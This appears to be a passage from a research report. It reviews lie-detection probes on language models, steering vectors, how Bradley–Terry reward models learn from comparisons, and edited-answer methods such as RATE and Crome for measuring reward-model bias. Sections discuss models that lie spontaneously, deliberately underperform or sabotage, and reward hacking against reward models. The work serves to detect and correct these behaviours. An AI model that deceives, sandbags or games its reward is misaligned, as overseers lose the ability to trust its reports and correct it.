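The researchers repaired the training data by adding examples in which the confounders favor the false answer. They started with the chat replies in the table's second row, such as true and false statements about where cities are, along with their negations. They then added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe is trained on both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest even though it disobeys the instruction. The model assigns more than 99% probability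 to the obedient wrong answer, so the true answer is also the less likely one.

This addition raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, as expected, because the new examples teach the probe the same distinction that the test measures. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because the training data contains no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. On two Gemma models, the new probe's average was at least 0.900, though it scored only 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3.

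### How much depends on the wording?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The set of facts accounted for 2.5% on Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers infer that these probes detect an intention to deceive, which differs between a white lie and a forgery, for example. The best wording for the contrasting pair also varied by test. On questions where a model knew the answer but had a reason to lie, the standard pair had an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Picking the best pair for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but those pairs were picked using the test results. A single pair chosen beforehand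 averaged only 0.721.

Variance alone doesn't show whether the wording changes the kind of intention or only the accidental differences that come with an instruction. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, even by playing down information. When a customer asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions about outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion with compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found.

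A model may also represent deception differently when it hasn't been told to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on request with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 89% on spontaneous ones. They did much worse at telling kinds of deception apart, recognising only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

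Sometimes the training pairs contain the right feature, but the probe gives it too little weight. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on a model that was deliberately underperforming, where it scored 0.606. They then split the activations into 100 components and used labelled examples of underperformance to choose about 14 of them. A probe still trained only on role-play, but restricted to those components, scored 0.832. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred poorly and seem to represent surface features of the role-play data.

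More data may help too. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and found them effective at detecting sabotage, particularly on larger models. The probes could also detect whether a model's answer under pressure matched the belief it gave without pressure. If the pressure favoured false answers, a probe that tracked compliance instead of truth should have done badly on this test. Lie probes may therefore still work despite the failures on role-play, but a high score is more convincing when the test includes cases where truth conflicts with the features that usually accompany it.

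### Steering some inputs the wrong way

Researchers can also steer a model with the same pairs by adding the average activation difference to its activations. If the pairs isolate a behaviour, this steering vector should make that behaviour more likely on every prompt.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. They measured how much the vector raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other one. The average effect was in the right direction, but the vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

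Averaging activation differences can hide how much they vary between questions. Suppose the differences for three questions, measured along one direction, are 2, 2 and −1. Their average is 1, so the vector points in the positive direction, which is wrong for the third question. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the average difference. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours.

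Other failures depend on the prompt that the researcher wants to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the most common type of failure involved prompts whose activations already pointed against the vector. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family. The paper interprets this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for those prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a different account, in which a model's output is extremely sensitive to changes along a few directions and responds erratically from one input to the next. A vector that partly follows those directions could then fail even if the pairs were good.

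### Small in the text, large in the model

The examples in a minimal pair differ only slightly in wording, but that difference can produce a large or complicated change in what the model represents. Steering experiments also show this. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for the same behaviour from the same questions, but varied whether the prompts contained instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors steered about equally well on average, but some were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

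Even a stable direction can represent the wrong feature. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) used pairs that were supposed to contrast texts with a concept and texts without it, but people found only 66% of the pairs they checked to be clean. The pairs for moral valence contrasted good with bad, so both texts expressed the concept. They still produced a stable direction that affected the model's behaviour, but it represented good versus bad instead of whether a text was about morality. An automatic check of how well the two groups separate would have passed these pairs, because good and bad separate perfectly.

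A better check is to add examples with the missing combinations of features. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) does this for a test of whether models give in to users who disagree with them. The test compared objections made at different times, but the timing changed together with whether the objection named a specific answer. The paper adds versions that vary each feature while holding the other fixed. The forced wrong answers in the repaired lie probe serve the same purpose. In ordinary examples, true answers also follow instructions, so the new examples add true answers that go against instructions and false answers that follow them.

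Researchers can only build combinations for confounders they suspect. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role prompt. Some other feature must have reversed the probe's ranking, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

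## What does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, but once trained it scores one answer at a time. The meaning of that score depends on what can be inferred from the choices.

### Less noise, but less information

A score out of 100 can take many values, whereas a choice between two answers gives at most one bit and can be worked out from their scores. Scores are therefore more informative if people are equally accurate at both tasks, an assumption that Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into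 choices by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher.

The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The times are medians for a whole task. Taglines and search results had no correct answers, so "error" for those tasks means disagreement between workers.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
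|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

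Comparing was faster in every task and less noisy in six of the seven. Cancellation alone can't explain this, because subtracting two scores from the same worker already removes any tendency to score everything high or low. Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. The exception matters here, though, since judging taglines is probably the task most like judging a chatbot's answers. (The 2014 version had comparisons slightly ahead on taglines, at 29% against 31%, so that task doesn't clearly favour either method.)

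Less noise per judgment doesn't settle the choice, because each comparison also contains less information. Suppose *d* items share *n* judgments equally, and a score has noise with standard deviation σ_c. Each item gets *n*/*d* scores, so averaging them leaves a squared error of σ_c²*d*/*n* per item. For comparisons with noise σ, Shah and colleagues proved that the best achievable error also grows with *d*/*n*, and that it lies between *b*₁σ²*d*/*n* and *b*₂σ²*d*/*n*. The factors *b*₁ and *b*₂ depend on how widely the items' quality varies relative to the noise. Comparing is therefore certain to be better when

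*b*₂σ² < σ_c²

and scoring is certain to be better when *b*₁σ² > σ_c². The number of items and judgments drops out of both conditions.

The constants in the 2014 paper leave a wide gap between the two conditions. Its *b*₂ is at least 80, so the proof supports using comparisons only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. The paper's practical advice, which is more useful, is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and then choose. When the researchers combined the judgments of five workers, comparisons gave more accurate estimates of distance and pitch, and the two methods were about equal on spelling.

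### Two dictionaries

Comparing can also change what people prefer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries, and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, an essay collection, gives the average prices:

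| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge. The evidence for a gap between the separate prices was weak (*p* = 0.1), but there was stronger evidence that the format changed the gap (*p* < 0.001).

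The joint verdict was right for anyone who wants to look things up. An experiment in Hsee (1998) is an even clearer case. People who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have more plates. The preference again reversed when people saw both sets.

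Other reversals have no obvious right answer. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a dispute between neighbours that could be settled with $600 for you and $800 for your neighbour, or with $500 each. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when people rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) lists a similar choice, between a politician who would create 5,000 jobs but has a minor conviction and one who would create 1,000 jobs and has no conviction.

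A comparison helps when it makes an important feature easier to judge, but it can mislead when it draws attention to a difference that would hardly matter to someone who had only one option. Most chatbot users read one answer, so a label from a side-by-side comparison may reward differences they would never notice.

Information about the scale, like an alternative, can make a feature easier to judge. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, someone who knows that the average test score is 600 can call 610 good and 590 bad without seeing the two together. People who score single answers may likewise do better with such information.

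### From choices to scores

A reward model turns the choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. If it gives answers A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores give a chance of one half. The training loss for a pair is −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the person actually made. If Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, then

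loss = log(1 + e^−Δ)

and its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − P). Each training step therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, both with a force of 1 − P. Suppose the model gives three answers to one prompt scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C.

| The person's choice | Δ | P | Loss | Force, 1 − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
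| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C over A | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A choice of C over A changes the scores about twenty times as much as a choice of A over C, because the model gave it a much lower probability. The change never shrinks to zero, so if everyone prefers A to B, training keeps widening the gap between their scores for as long as it runs. If 73% of people prefer A, the gap settles at 1, where the changes in opposite directions cancel out.

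The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much better one answer is. If 99% of people prefer 56 to 54 as the product of 7 and 8, the gap is log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If 60% prefer one poem about a goldfish to another, the gap is 0.4. The first gap is about eleven times as large as the second, but that doesn't mean the difference in quality is too.

### No zero and no common scale

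Now add any amount *c*(*x*) to the score of every answer to prompt *x*. The amount can be different for each prompt, but it can't depend on the answer:

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*)

For answers A and B to the same prompt,

*r*′(*x*, A) − *r*′(*x*, B) = *r*(*x*, A) + *c*(*x*) − *r*(*x*, B) − *c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)

The predicted chance, the loss and the force depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score changes none of them. For example, scores of 12, 11 and 9 fit the choices between A, B and C exactly as well as 2, 1 and −1.

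Shah and colleagues describe the same problem using a graph with a line between any two items that someone has compared. The data can determine all the scores relative to each other only if a path of comparisons connects every pair of items. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt's answers form a separate group with its own unknown *c*(*x*). A trained network still gives each group some level, but that level comes from the network's starting weights and design, and from what it learned on other prompts.

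Comparisons within a prompt therefore don't determine the zero point or, as the sum and the poems show, give a common scale of quality across prompts. They also can't establish whether either answer is acceptable. Suppose answers A, B and C say that the railway from the beginning of this report opened in 1980, 1950 and 1887, when it actually opened in 1987. People who know the correct date might prefer whichever answer is closer, and their choices could produce scores of 2, 1 and −1. Three correct answers that differed only in clarity could produce the same scores.

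The missing zero does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. In principle it doesn't affect training a policy either, because *c*(*x*) is the same whatever the policy writes. It does matter when a developer wants to block every answer below a cut-off or compare average scores on two sets of prompts. The missing common scale can affect training. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so prompts with wide score gaps influence the policy more than prompts with narrow ones.

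### Trained on differences, used on single answers

A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each answer on its own, but it learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. Whatever both answers in a pair share cancels out, so if nearly all the training answers are in complete sentences, the comparisons contain little information about how to score a list of fragments. The reward model will still score such lists if a policy being trained drifts towards them.

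Policy training needs a reward for each answer, but some judges always read answers in pairs. The obvious solution is to compare every answer with every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* answers, or 28 for 8 answers and 4,950 for 100. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) add in *PaTaRM* that converting the verdicts into rewards introduces errors and makes training less stable.

### One comparison per answer

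The Bradley–Terry model was designed for items that are each compared with many others. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a public chatbot ranking with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer usually appears in only one comparison, so *N* answers yield about *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons.

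A reward model avoids this by predicting scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one answer also applies to similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that this can work for a simple neural network that takes numerical summaries of the prompt and answer as input. If the true reward varies smoothly enough with those summaries, and training comes close enough to the best fit, the predicted differences in reward between answers approach the true ones as the data grows. The network then recovers the reward up to an added constant.

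The guarantee is weaker for one-sided pairs. The error bound divides by a quantity close to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even match but about 0.01 if one answer wins 99% of the time. In theory, then, developers should compare answers of similar quality. The experiments in the same paper point the other way. The researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and formed pairs from the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to pick better answers, while pairs of the best and worst answers worked well. The likely reason is labelling error, because the simulated annotators made more mistakes on close pairs, as people probably do. (These answers were close in quality but not necessarily in wording, so they weren't near-copies.)

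Sun and colleagues also question whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry loss. To pick the best of 500 answers, a model only has to rank them correctly, so its scores can be any order-preserving transformation of the true rewards. They therefore split up the pairs, labelled each answer as a winner or a loser, and trained an ordinary classifier on single answers. Each prompt still supplied one winner and one loser, so the prompt alone couldn't predict the label. In more than 12,000 runs, the classifier generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry model, though the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

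Preserving order may not be enough for training a policy, because training depends on average reward. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and −1 for A, B and C, a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5, which is worse than the 1 it would get by always writing B. Replacing each score *r* with e^*r* keeps the order but changes the scores to 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. The policy that mixes A and C now averages 3.88, which is better than the 2.72 from always writing B.

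One way to put scores for different prompts on a common scale is to compare answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues found that this produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But their labels came from another reward model, which can score any answer. A person would have to decide whether a good poem about a goldfish is better than a mediocre explanation of how to treat a burn. And if the labelling model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, the baseline of its scores for each prompt would have been partly arbitrary.

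### Adding ratings of single answers

A more direct way to get an absolute scale is to collect some absolute scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs. One learned from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learned to predict ratings of single answers on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, using a squared-error loss. Both outputs depended on the same internal features, and training minimised the sum of the two losses.

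The researchers tested whether this reduces reward hacking on prompts from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. In one test, each reward model picked the best of up to 405 answers. The gold score fell as the number of answers grew with an earlier method that adds text generation to reward-model training. In a second test, the researchers used the reward models to train a policy, and the gold score fell with a method that scores quality and length separately. The gold score rose with the joint model in both tests. When the researchers built the reward models on the larger Mistral 7B, even the ordinary Bradley–Terry model showed no clear reward hacking, but the joint model still did better.

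The comparison output alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs, so the ratings seem to help mainly by improving the shared features. The ratings don't give the comparison output a zero point, because its loss still depends only on differences between scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that an answer's average predicted rating is at least *c* times its comparison score minus some ε, where *c* is a constant. But this guarantee is useful only if ε is small, because the proof assumes bounded features, for which a large enough ε always exists.

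The comparisons also improved the model's ratings. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, a Mistral model trained only on ratings was right 66.0% of the time. Adding 40,000 comparisons raised this to 79.9%. This is a practical reason to combine the two kinds of data, since ratings of single answers are expensive to collect.

### Single-answer judges trained on pairs

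Two recent methods, PaTaRM and *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), use comparisons to train a language model as a judge that reads one answer, writes an assessment and gives a score. Both have the judge evaluate the preferred and rejected answers separately, several times each, and then compare the scores.

In an example from Jian and colleagues, the preferred answer has an average score of 7.1 and the rejected answer has an average of 5.2. An evaluation of the preferred answer is rewarded if its score is above the rejected answer's average, so a score of 8.2 earns a reward and 4.3 does not. An evaluation of the rejected answer is rewarded if its score is below the preferred answer's average, so a score of 4 earns a reward and 7.2 does not. Training makes the rewarded kinds of evaluation more common.

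Subtracting 2 from every score in this example would leave every reward the same, so these methods, like the Bradley–Terry loss, are unaffected by shifting all scores equally. If the judge's scores have an absolute meaning, it must come from somewhere else, such as what the language model already associates with 7 out of 10. PaTaRM also gives the judge written criteria and has it add more for each prompt, which may help in the same way as knowing the average test score.

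An experiment with wrong labels supports this explanation. When Jian and colleagues randomly flipped half the preference labels, a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, because such labels contain no information about which answer is better. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first but then recovered, which must have been due to the language model or an earlier stage of training, not the flipped labels.

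With normal labels and the same training data, neither PaTaRM nor the Bradley–Terry model was better on both tests:

| Model | RewardBench | *RM-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

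PaTaRM's advantage over Bradley–Terry in use also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the 8-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of eight answers from a small Qwen model, PaTaRM's picks beat a fixed rival model's answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for Bradley–Terry's. With answers from GPT-4o mini, both won about 59.9% of the time.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of 32-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons. Averaged over *RM-Bench* and JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scored 71.6, the IRPM judge 77.1 and a judge that read both answers together 77.7. The judge that read both answers did better than the IRPM judge on *RM-Bench* (84.3 against 79.6), where some pairs are near-copies with inserted errors, but worse on JudgeBench (71.1 against 74.6). This fits the idea that seeing the alternative helps most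 when the differences are small, though two tests are weak evidence.

Both papers also found that training can collapse if the reward for separating the scores is badly designed. In IRPM, training collapsed when the reward kept growing with the gap between preferred and rejected answers, because the judge kept widening the gap after it had the order right. In PaTaRM, training the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed with a fixed reward for any gap in the right direction, but was stable with a reward of 1.2 for gaps of up to 2 points and 1.4 for larger ones. Some extra reward for a clear gap may therefore help, as long as the reward stops growing.

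None of these accuracy figures shows that a judge has an absolute scale. RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench all test how a judge orders answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt would not change the results. Testing for an absolute scale would require people to label answers to many prompts individually as acceptable or not. Researchers could then check whether a single cut-off score separates the acceptable answers from the rest, as Li and Kim did for grammar.

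## Can edited answers reveal and correct what a reward model rewards?

A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still add points for something irrelevant, such as length. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers is not enough to detect this, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and nothing for length. If 80% of the long answers in a collection are correct and only 40% of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8. The gap comes entirely from correctness, and a larger collection would show the same gap.

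Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward when that attribute changes and everything else about the answer stays the same:

effect = average of [*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₀)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is an answer with the attribute and *y*₀ is the same answer without it, so each term comes from a minimal pair. The effect can depend on the starting point. For example, shortening a long answer may lower the reward more than lengthening a short one raises it, so they also calculate the effect separately for answers that originally had the attribute and answers that didn't.

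A dataset contains only one member of each pair, so someone has to write the other. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to do this by changing only the attribute. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Rewriting an answer twice

When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it also corrects typos, tidies formatting and shifts the tone, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original attribute, and they compare the two rewrites rather than the first rewrite and the original.

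They tested the idea on an attribute that shouldn't matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of them went through these versions:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite: "Great to see some of…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

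Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. In general, if the attribute adds *w* to the score, the typos subtract *t* and the rest of the review adds *b*, then the original scores *b* + *w* − *t*, the first rewrite scores *b* and the second scores *b* + *w*. The first comparison therefore gives *w* − *t*, and the second gives *w*.

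As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words in the vowel reviews, the estimates from both the raw averages and the single rewrites became increasingly negative, while those from the double rewrites stayed near zero. They repeated the check with a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length, in place of the reward model. As they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, the raw averages followed the correlation between length and sentiment, the single-rewrite estimates fell slowly, and the double-rewrite estimates stayed about the same.

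The method makes two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4o's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They can vary from answer to answer, as long as GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when adding the attribute as when removing it. The second is that the side effects change the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Suppose a long answer scores 2 points higher than a short one when neither has typos, but typos lower a long answer's score by 3 points and a short one's by only 1. The double rewrite would report an effect of 2, because GPT-4o has removed the typos from both versions. In the originals, which have typos, the effect of length is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if both assumptions hold. They offer this as proof that the method can work, but don't suggest that the assumptions always hold.

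Some of the paper's own examples seem to break the first assumption. In one, a chatbot lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student. GPT-4o had to make the answer negative, so it changed "able" to "unable". When it made the answer positive again, the list went back to what the degree prepares people for. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the negative rewrite and 0.109 for the positive one, so comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of positive sentiment at 0.070. But the negative rewrite is also a wrong answer to the question. The first rewrite introduced that error and the second removed it, so the error doesn't cancel out in the comparison. In another example, GPT-4o changed "It's great to try some basic relaxation techniques" to "It's frustrating to try" them, which leaves the advice intact, and the effect was only 0.008.

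### Is length bias real?

On several leading reward models of the time, the double rewrites gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the raw averages did, and larger effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also looked at a reward model trained to remove this and other biases from an earlier model. They estimated that the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

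The paper prints eight random examples of length edits to answers from an online forum, with the rewards from ArmoRM. Averaged over the eight, comparing each original with its first rewrite puts the effect of length at 0.019, and comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.002. Two of the examples help to explain the difference:

| Subject of the answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
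| First-person shooter games | Short, 0.117 | Long, 0.155 | Short, 0.147 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long, 0.140 | Short, 0.133 | Long, 0.125 |

The original answer about games has no capital letters. Lengthening it raised the reward by 0.038, but shortening the longer version lowered it by only 0.007, so most of the gain probably came from the tidier prose rather than the added length.

The answer about baseball is harder to interpret. It lost reward when GPT-4o shortened it and lost more when GPT-4o made it long again. The second rewrite started from the short version, so it couldn't restore details that the first had cut, and it may have added padding instead. If that happens often, the double rewrite measures the effect on reward of length without new information, which is a reasonable definition of length bias. It would be a weaker measure of how a reward model scores answers that are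 long because the writer had more to say.

### Tests built from near-identical answers

An effect on reward does the most harm when it is large enough to put the wrong answer first. *RM-Bench* tests for this and opens with three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a 2024 reward model gave it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding an uninformative clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66, which is higher than the correct answer's.

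The benchmark has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Every correct version is compared with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons. The three in which the styles match are called "normal". The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the incorrect answer does in the three "hard" ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models in 2024, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Each answer's content is meant to stay the same across styles, so style accounts for most of the 42-point difference between the easy and hard scores.

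Language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict have since done better overall. For example, the judge from Song and colleagues scored 84.3%. Ordinary reward models, which output only a number, have improved less, as a later table shows.

Some pairs differ more than the cat example. In mathematics and coding, the two answers are separate attempts by GPT-4o, one right and one wrong. For harmful requests, the good and bad answers come from different models. Even in the chat section, where a model inserted the errors, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351. A reward model that favours longer answers is therefore at a disadvantage in the "normal" comparisons too.

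reWordBench, a test Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It applies 28 changes to answer pairs from RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better. Some are trivial, such as putting quotation marks around the text, adding a random Twitter handle or appending "and true is true". Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back, and these can alter the meaning slightly. A few target particular subjects. For example, one adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program, which doesn't change how the program runs.

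The original reWordBench data wasn't public, so Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, rebuilt it from the description. An ordinary reward model they trained from Gemma-2-9B ranked 79.1% of pairs correctly on RewardBench and 61.5% on their version of reWordBench.

### Upgrades, downgrades and ties

Srivastava and colleagues then tried to correct the problem with edited training data. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or clarity. For each quality, it then writes a version of the preferred answer that is worse in that respect and a version of the rejected answer that is better in that respect, with instructions to change nothing else. Gemini checks the results. Each edited answer and its original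 form a new pair, and the reward model learns from these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs are meant to teach the model to respond to each quality separately.

An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, and then the pair teaches the reward model to value length as well. Crome's second kind of pair is supposed to prevent this. It puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so neither should earn more for its length or its bullet points. If *P* is the predicted chance that the first answer beats the second, the loss for a tie is

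loss = −½ [log *P* + log(1 − *P*)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when *P* is one half and the two scores are equal. A gap of 2 points raises it to 1.13, so training pulls the scores together.

The ties leave a loophole, though. Imagine a reward model whose score is

relevance × (quality + bullet points)

With an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so both answers score zero and fully satisfy the tie label. With the right question, bullet points still earn reward. Srivastava and colleagues say nearly the same thing, explaining that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. The ties can remove that remaining reward only if ignoring bullet points everywhere is simpler for a network to learn than ignoring them only in irrelevant answers.

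The ties seem to help in practice, since every version of Crome that included them was more robust than one trained on the quality edits alone. One alternative closes the loophole in principle. It keeps the original question, rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content but not in style, and labels the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten content never matched perfectly, and they prefer the unrelated questions because those require no further editing.

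The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The RRM baseline is an earlier method that adds pairs made with answers to other questions. The models in the first three rows read both answers and pick one, while those in the last three score one answer at a time.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both, ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
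| Reads both, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Reads both, Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scores one, ordinary | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scores one, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scores one, Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome improved both the model that scores single answers and the model that compares answers, and the comparing model gained more. The largest gains over RRM on RewardBench were in safety, where the comparing model scored 87.1 with Crome and 74.7 with RRM. On that benchmark's difficult chat questions, the model that scores single answers got 65.8 with Crome and 69.2 with RRM. Crome was also slightly less accurate on held-out pairs from its own training source. That could be a good sign, since those pairs probably contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, and a model that ignores those correlations gets fewer of the pairs right.

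### Picking the best of many answers

Srivastava and colleagues also had Gemma-2-9B write several answers to each of 2,985 prompts, then had Crome and the ordinary reward model each choose the best answer to each prompt. GPT-4 compared the two choices.

| Answers to choose from | Crome's pick better | Ordinary pick better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
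| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
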